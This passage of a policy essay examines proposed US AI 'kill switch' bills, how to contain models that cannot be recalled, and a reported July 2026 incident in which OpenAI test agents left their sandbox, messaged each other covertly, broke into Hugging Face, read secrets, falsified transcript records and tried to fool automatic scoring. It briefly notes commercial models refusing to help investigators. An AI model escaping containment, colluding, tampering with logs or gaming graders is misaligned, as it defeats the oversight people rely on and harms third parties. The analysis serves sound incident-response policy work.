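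The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could require anything from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and officials would check that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

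The trigger has an odd gap for models that help a user do harm. The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which mostly means that a model has escaped control, concealed something from its monitors, resisted shutdown or caused great harm through unintended conduct. If the water company had told its agent not to touch the chlorine, the June poisoning would probably count, because the bill covers a system that disobeys its operator around critical infrastructure. The Friday-evening pathogen problem probably would not count until at least 10 people had died or the damage had reached $100 million, because a model that helps a murderer is following instructions.

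The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for a law about emergencies. It excludes events during "structured testing", so a company could argue that an agent's escape from a test is exempt. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the calls for a kill switch to such an escape by an OpenAI agent.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Commerce Secretary act before anyone is hurt. The risk must be "present or impending", and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Help with a biological weapon counts if the information isn't publicly available, so the Secretary could act on the pathogen problem that Friday. The chlorine error might not qualify. The Secretary's order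 could cover the whole model or only particular users and purposes, and could apply to a model the company uses only internally.

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to correct the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding of the facts by the Secretary, lasts 90 days and can be renewed if a new finding supports it. Every order must specify what would end it, which outsiders couldn't see in June. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years.

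*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that the bill makes developers report far more than officials can act on. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, including loss of control of a model, need not involve any harm. But the Secretary could suspend a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. That threshold is probably right for a full shutdown, although a lower one might make sense for a mild restriction, such as making a developer slow a model down while it investigates.

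The bill would also be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms this reading. The bill would make a repeat of the June withdrawal harder but not impossible, since officials could argue that foreign espionage is a reason separate from catastrophic risk and use export controls again.

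Anthropic had been quietly pitching its draft AI safety bill on Capitol Hill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), and the draft became public when Politico published it. Its thresholds for harm are similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model. No other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough", but it has not promised to drop the court requirement.

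If the two House bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Semafor reported in September that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, but the senators had not released the text.

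### Should a judge have to agree first?

The June withdrawal is the best argument for requiring a court's approval. One department acted without consulting the others, relied on a new reading of the law, and did not publish its reasons. A judge would at least have asked for evidence. This protection matters most when officials have other reasons to dislike a company. Hashim (2026) strongly criticises the draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, but accepts that it comes from a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch".

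Anthropic's position is also somewhat consistent with what it proposed in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with rules designed to prevent overreach, and a court order is a form of that authority.

The main argument against requiring a court order is the time it would take. On the Friday evening of the pathogen discovery, the Commerce Department would need to find out what the model can do, write a detailed case and find a judge. Courts can issue emergency orders within a day, but Hashim explains that under Anthropic's draft the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. Few judges know enough about biology or AI to decide such questions quickly. The department might also have to reveal sensitive information about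 the danger to make its case.

The draft also favors leaving the model available. It would have the judge consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that it doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission is hard to defend in a safety bill and easy to correct. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today, because it blocks other legal routes.

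A needless suspension costs the developer money and disrupts its customers, sometimes seriously, but officials can lift it. If a dangerous model stays available and gives someone instructions for making a pathogen, nobody can take them back. For the worst dangers, then, it seems better to let an official act first and have a judge review the order soon afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act roughly follows that approach, but it allows court review too late. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose would run it, and the decision could take 30 days. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before a judge saw the evidence.

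The Kill Switch Act is better in this respect, because a company could go straight to a federal appeals court. But it sets no deadline for the court's decision, and the order would apparently stay in force unless the judges intervened. Congress could combine the stronger parts of the two bills by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately for an imminent danger and requiring a judge to review the evidence within, say, a week. The judge should weigh the harm on both sides, and the suspension should stay in force until the judge rules.

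## Containing a model that cannot be recalled

An order to a developer can't switch off copies of a model on other people's computers, however quickly a judge reviews it. Copies can end up there because the developer published the weights, because someone stole them, or because an AI system copied itself. The last case is part of what OpenAI had in mind when it called for containment playbooks. The practical problem differs in each case. A published model has many users, most of them harmless. A thief has good reason to hide the stolen copy. A system that copies itself could keep spreading while officials organize a response.

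*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. When control cannot be regained, the only useful work is what was done beforehand to make it harder for an AI system to find anything to attack. Officials probably won't know at first which kind of incident they are dealing with.

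### What is left once nobody can cut off access

If the model that gave out pathogen instructions on that Friday evening had been open-weight, five kinds of measure would still be available. All except warning the public would depend mainly on people other than the developer.

| Measure | Who could take it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove copies from hosting sites | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites | Copies that people have already saved, and sites that ignore requests |
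| Cut off computing power | Cloud companies, and governments that control chip sales | Privately owned chips, hijacked machines, uncooperative countries |
| Protect likely targets | Software makers, infrastructure operators, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Owners who are slow to install repairs, and dangers with no quick repair |
| Trace and isolate running copies | Owners of the machines, network operators, police | Hidden machines, foreign machines, copies that move |
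| Warn the public | Governments, developers, the news media | Warnings too vague to act on, or detailed enough to help attackers |

Removing a model from hosting sites is quick and cheap, so it is a sensible first step. But popular models spread fast. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and its staff would also have to look for modified versions under other names. Removal also doesn't help when a model has been stolen and the thief never posted it.

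Cloud companies have more power, because the largest models need expensive chips that many people rent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies renting out computing power watch for signs of an AI system copying itself and suspend its access to hardware. Cloud companies may be able to spot a system that spreads by itself. They would find it much harder to spot one customer asking an open model about pathogens, because thousands of others are running the same model for ordinary work and the companies don't read their prompts. Governments can also restrict chip sales, but that does little about chips people already have.

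Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that governments track computing resources better. The two House bills on suspending models mainly target developers, so they would be of limited help with a copy in someone else's data centre.

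Protecting the targets works no matter who has the weights. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the software's makers can repair them. Human bodies can't be repaired in the same way, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can prepare tests and vaccines. These measures take weeks or months unless someone has started early.

Tracing can fail even when the agent acts in public. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The operator and the underlying model remained unidentified, so a government that wanted to stop the agent would not have known whom to contact.

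In early 2026, China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The agent had spread quickly through China's technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators also restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Warnings and restrictions like these are a sensible way to contain software that nobody can recall, since a government can at least control its own offices. They give much less protection against someone who wants the software because it is dangerous.

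### The Conficker worm

The best historical evidence on containing software that copies itself comes from Conficker, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers on 21 November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Conficker used about four weeks earlier, but an estimated 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Millions of computers with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get the patch. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports that the worm infected 7 million to 15 million machines.

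The infected machines formed a botnet, a network that the worm's author could control remotely. Early versions of the worm checked 250 internet addresses a day for instructions, from a list that changed daily. If defenders could register or block those addresses before the author could use them, the machines would receive no instructions.

An informal alliance called the Conficker Working Group set out to do this. It included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, internet domain operators, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide. Route Fifty (2011) puts the membership at more than 30 organisations, including the FBI. No government ran the group, and it had no official sponsor. Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*.

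The author noticed, and in February 2009 a new version appeared. Despite the group's work, it reached nearly a million machines that already had an older version. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to get all those countries to cooperate, and it blocked most of the addresses it needed to. The Rendon Group credits this largely to ICANN and the national domain operators, without whom those doing the blocking could have done little.

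Members regarded keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success. They were probably right, but the evidence comes mostly from them. The study relied heavily on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft. ICANN records that the worm had begun using direct connections between infected machines, and that a further version became active on some of them in April 2009, so the author had apparently kept some control. It is also hard to say what the group prevented, because nobody knew what the author intended to do with the botnet.

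Cleaning the infected machines went badly, and the group considered this its biggest failure. In January 2011 the worm was still on more than five million computers, according to the AFP report *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011). Four years later it was still on nearly a million, although the attackers had long abandoned the botnet. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports a median decline of 37% a year across countries. At that rate, the number of infected machines halves in about a year and a half.

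Australia, Germany and Ireland, among others, ran national programmes to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that these had any effect on Conficker. Differences such as how many people used unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. Some internet providers may have left the infected machines alone because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Leaving them was risky because about 284,000 of the machines also carried another piece of malicious software, GameOver Zeus, according to The Register (2015).

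Containing an AI system could be harder than containing Conficker. The machines Conficker infected mostly needed orders from its author, so cutting off contact left them fairly harmless. A capable AI agent could keep operating without orders. It might also find new flaws to exploit after people had fixed the first one, whereas Conficker's author had to write and distribute each new version. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated an AI-driven worm in 2026, so this is no longer purely hypothetical.

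A frontier model could be easier to contain than Conficker in one respect, because it needs powerful chips, and whoever pays for those is more likely to notice that something else is using them. Conficker could run on an old office computer that nobody had updated for years. Cleaning up after a model might therefore involve thousands of machines in data centres rather than millions in homes and offices. That advantage will shrink if smaller models become capable enough to do serious damage.

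### When does it become an emergency?

The Conficker group formed because people in computer security happened to know each other, and it later recommended a formal way to alert the US government. A similar alert for AI would need a trigger, but in 2025 Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should prompt an emergency response. Two proposals try to set such thresholds, one for a single country and one for international use.

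The national proposal comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident.

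If a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur make a pathogen, the Friday-evening discovery would count as an incident immediately, even though nobody had made one yet. Staff could decide this without predicting how many people might die. The weakness is that developers could avoid incidents by claiming very little. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that a government body could review each case before release to make sure it contains broad claims, such as the absence of unacceptable cyber risk.

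Gomez and colleagues ask when an incident in one country should bring in others. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight criteria:

1. Did an AI system cause the incident or contribute to it?
2. Is the incident within scope? Countries may disagree about military uses, for example.
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of incidents with a common cause?
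5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Could the harm be irreversible?
8. Was it a near-miss or a warning of a hazard?

The third criterion matters most for models that nobody can recall. It covers the theft of weights from a model that would significantly help people do harm, expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. These cases are reportable before anyone has confirmed harm. This seems clearly right, because a developer can see that someone has copied its weights but not what the thief does with them. If the rule required confirmed harm, the best-informed company would have nothing to report.

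Under the framework, though, other countries would hear at once if a thief took a dangerous model's weights. If a company deliberately published weights that were just as dangerous, that would not count as theft, and other countries would apparently not be alerted until something else went wrong.

The framework has three possible outcomes: escalation to an international response, an alert that offers information or support, or no action. The researchers tried it on ten documented incidents.

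| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored hackers using an AI coding tool; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the deliberate seeding of AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | A database exposed on a platform for AI agents; the coding agent that targeted a software maintainer |
| No action (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a violent user |

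The tests showed that rules that assess one incident at a time miss harm that builds up across many small ones, and that phrases borrowed from legislation are hard to apply quickly. They also showed that better data from AI companies would not have revealed the Russian campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered. But the framework's own designers ran the tests as desk exercises, and they accept that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The trigger most relevant to a model that cannot be recalled was tested least, because none of the ten original incidents involved stolen weights or a system copying itself.

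### Who would act?

Ortega's plan would require developers to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment and could then investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. OpenAI's proposals gave no official that kind of authority.

Ortega leaves open-weight models out of scope, noting only that whoever hosts one might be responsible for reporting. Some of the plan would still work for these models because it doesn't depend on retrieving them. The agency would help power companies restore the electricity grid if an AI-assisted attack brought it down, and would encourage rapid vaccine production if an engineered pathogen were released. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of the plan, adds that the agency could bring together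 specialists in AI, bioweapons and pandemics.

China has the advantage of an emergency system that already exists. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and the country's cybersecurity standards committee adopted the same structure in its guidelines for generative AI services, which it issued in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper had the title *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* in 2025, suggest how to extend it to catastrophes:

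| Phase | Examples of what they propose |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards that tighten as a model becomes more dangerous; direct channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; watching for suspicious prompts and for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restricting or suspending dangerous models; cutting off their computing power; reporting to regulators or the public |
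| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame; regular exercises based on past incidents and near-misses |

Most of the detail is in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That priority is reasonable for open-weight models, because publishing is the last decision the developer fully controls. But a country where several companies release powerful open models also needs ways to respond when prevention fails. Of the response measures, only cutting off computing power could stop a copy outside the developer's control.

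### RAND's last resorts

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options, none of them attractive, that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone if an AI system had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of a data centre might protect the targeted machines, while the pulse could badly damage the electricity grid. Other nuclear powers might reasonably conclude that they were under attack.

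Shutting down the internet would be no simpler. Twelve organisations run the root servers for its address system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Switching off those servers would not be enough, because many other computers keep copies of the address records and a capable AI system could do without the records. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the system's spread. People would then have to find and delete the copies of the AI system without using the internet to coordinate, while hospitals, banks and power companies were struggling.

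The third option is to fight the rogue system with other AI tools. One kind would spread through the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another would hunt for copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, partly because the defenders could use whole data centres while the rogue system would have only the computing power it could find. But the tools don't exist, and one independent enough to win might itself be difficult to control.

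Vermeer deliberately leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would often be better if officials knew where the copies were running. The paper's most useful conclusion is that a country acting alone at short notice probably won't succeed, so governments need to arrange cooperation with other countries beforehand. The Conficker group arranged cooperation in three weeks, but it was asking countries to block web addresses rather than switch off data centres.

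### What anyone has practised

Few of these ideas have got beyond paper.

| Proposal | What people have tried | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega's incident regime | Nothing beyond a hypothetical example | The whole regime |
| China's four-phase system | Responses to natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies | The measures that Zhang and colleagues propose for a self-copying AI |
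| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | A desk test on ten past incidents | Use by governments during a live incident |
| Vermeer's three options | Nothing | All three |

RAND also ran a crisis simulation four times in 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In total, 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played senior members of the National Security Council. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

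Participants could hardly choose a response because they didn't know who was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If a rogue AI system had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they didn't think they could do both. They found some measures worth taking either way, including protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones.

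Participants also wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one. In two of the runs, they worried about public panic and how people might try to defend themselves against the AI. The runs were two-hour discussions that required no preparation, so they are decent evidence of what officials would want to know, but they can't show whether any particular measure works.

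In a more informative exercise, a government could release a harmless test model, wait a few weeks, and then ask hosting sites and cloud companies on a Saturday morning to find every copy they could. It could then publish how long they took to answer, how many copies they removed, and how many were still running a month later.

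## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open models. OpenAI had not intended this. It was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

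The research model should have been easy to contain. It ran on servers that OpenAI controlled and had no customers, so OpenAI could have stopped it at any time without disrupting anyone's business. The hard parts were noticing the problem and deciding it was serious enough to stop the test.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published in late August. One is OpenAI's technical report on what happened and how the company responded. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

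### From the first message to public disclosure

OpenAI's report supplies the dates below. The last column counts days from 11 July, when the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before or after |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal server | 60 before |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 46 before |
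| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 4–5 July | The shared server fails; staff find that someone has taken it over, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | 5 after |
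| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

OpenAI began stopping the test 22 days after the June alert. It made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement, told Hugging Face that same day, and told the public the next day.

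The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these were for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A faster decision to stop the runs would have prevented at least some of this access.

OpenAI also got this alert partly by luck. The alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. Nothing had alerted the company to the intrusion itself. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face or the police traced the intrusion back to it.

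After stopping the test, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the first runs stopped, they found and shut down another version, so OpenAI evidently had no quick way to find everything that was running.

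The June alert, the server failure on the Fourth of July holiday, the start of the intrusion and the alert on 19 July all fell on weekends. Staff did respond to the alerts, but a playbook should assume that a small on-call team may have to make the first decision, and give that team a safe default.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out serious security signals. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they got in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. By then, the company had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement.

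Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the first ones it tried unexpectedly refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. Developers of hosted models could help by putting incident responders on an allowlist in advance.

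OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Apparently neither company realised that it was talking to the other party in the incident. When they compared evidence three days later, they found that Hugging Face had already replaced two credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Exchanging technical details on 17 July might have saved three days, though it's unclear how much Hugging Face had found by then.

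The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Law enforcement is the obvious choice for a break-in by an unknown attacker, but it may be less well equipped to ask every AI developer whether one of its tests has gone wrong. A national AI institute with contacts at each company could have done that in an afternoon.

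### Would a near-miss rule have helped?

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July, before the intrusion. Apart from whether the law already required a report, the more general question is whether a rule on reporting near-misses would have covered these signs, and whether anyone who received a report could have changed what happened.

By 26 May, agents that couldn't get a file they needed had begun leaving notes for each other, and some had reached the internet without permission. Nobody had been harmed, so the OECD would class this as a hazard. A reporting rule that also covered broken controls would have led to a report of the internet access, as long as the team that noticed it knew about the rule.

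Under OpenAI's April proposal, such a report would have gone to unspecified "authorities". The most useful recipient was probably inside OpenAI. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team at the company had seen about six weeks earlier.

This warning left OpenAI the most time to act, and acting on it could have done the most good. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could still leave messages and reach the internet, and its later review found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. If OpenAI had fixed the environment in May, the model might have been much less likely to behave as it did in July.

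Hugging Face could also have benefited from a warning. OpenAI's investigation found that on 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had written files to Hugging Face's site through other people's accounts. It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time, and a duty to report would not have helped if nobody did.

After the alert on 27 June, staff this time investigated and traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. One possible reason is that strange network activity looks fairly normal during a test of hacking ability.

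A reporting rule that relied on the same people's judgement would probably have failed, because staff who think a test is safe to continue are unlikely to report it as a near-miss. An objective definition, like the one the NTSB recommended after the Washington collision, would probably work better. For example, the rule could require companies to report any agent that contacts a system outside its assigned environment, whether or not staff think it is dangerous.

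A report could have gone to a separate safety team at OpenAI or to CAISI, the US government's testing body. Either would have had two weeks to ask why the test was still running. The internal team seems the better choice, because CAISI would have needed the logs and people who could interpret them.

The server failed on 4 July. By the end of the next day, responders had evidence of an administrator-level takeover, which almost any near-miss rule would cover. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked, and on 6 July told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July.

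OpenAI quickly reported a software flaw, which helped JFrog fix it and was useful to JFrog's other customers. But the report did nothing about the agents' willingness to look for another flaw, and the agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight on 8 July.

Keeping the test switched off would have prevented the intrusion, because the agents responsible came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. Someone outside the team who received a report about the agents' behaviour on 6 July would have had a day to ask what would stop them from doing it again. A day isn't long, but this is the incident's best example of a report that could have changed the outcome.

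The table applies the 24-hour deadline in Ortega's proposal and the 15-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| What staff noticed | Report due within 24 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, about 26 May | 27 May | 10 June |
| Alert, 27 June | 28 June | 12 July |
| Takeover of the server, 5 July | 6 July | 20 July |

Under a 15-day deadline, the report on the June alert would have been due in the middle of the intrusion, and the report on the takeover on the day OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened. The bill's exemption for testing might have covered all three events anyway.

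A report could have helped other developers even if it had arrived too late for Hugging Face. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model after many attempts, and some may be impossible by mistake. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, apparently because agents that couldn't solve them honestly kept looking for another way. Any company running the same test would want to know that. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement would be a natural channel for such a report, though it doesn't include Hugging Face.

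### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. They could not run the research model themselves.

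The investigators had much better access than NHTSA had when it first asked Cruise about its crash. The original plan was for two days, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. They revised their findings substantially each time, so a two-day investigation would have produced a noticeably worse report.

The scope was narrow, however. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, including one OpenAI added on whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs.

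The investigators therefore did not examine the decisions to continue the test on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July, which are the two most relevant to someone writing a playbook. OpenAI's account is the main public source on both. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

On the agents' behaviour, Wijk and colleagues found a great deal:

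- About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other made contact, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- Of the 533 that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.
- Agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that agents had falsified.

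Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits OpenAI's statement that the research model was mainly responsible.

The two accounts differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had no use for an honest solution. If Wijk and colleagues are right, OpenAI could hide the answers more carefully and still leave agents with a reason to break in somewhere.

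The two reports also differ on whether agents' tampering affected the records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors rely on separate logs, although neither report establishes this. The false entries were small, obvious tests, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler ones. Companies that want outsiders to trust their logs will need to keep them where agents can't reach them.

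OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including the impossible tasks. The investigators couldn't test this claim because they weren't allowed to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. But OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run for the research model, which suggests the incident may be less rare than OpenAI says.

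### How independent was it?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls during editing.

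*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reaches conclusions that conflict with OpenAI's and is open about what the investigators couldn't examine, so a commenter on the forum LessWrong went too far in arguing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the commenter is right that METR depends on OpenAI for future access, which gives OpenAI influence even if it never removes a word. Companies help the NTSB with its investigations too, but OpenAI had far more control over this one. It chose its investigators, set the dates and could have declined to have an investigation at all.

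A state can demand evidence without being invited, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attacks. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of obstructing state investigations and endangering state and private computer systems. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times. That number depends on what counts as one escape, since hundreds of agents took part in the July attack alone. If the figure is roughly right, OpenAI had many more warnings to learn from than those in its August timeline.

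On the same day, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out procedures for agreeing the scope, resolving disputes and publishing results. Settling those terms before an incident is clearly better than negotiating them a week afterwards. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

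### What OpenAI changed

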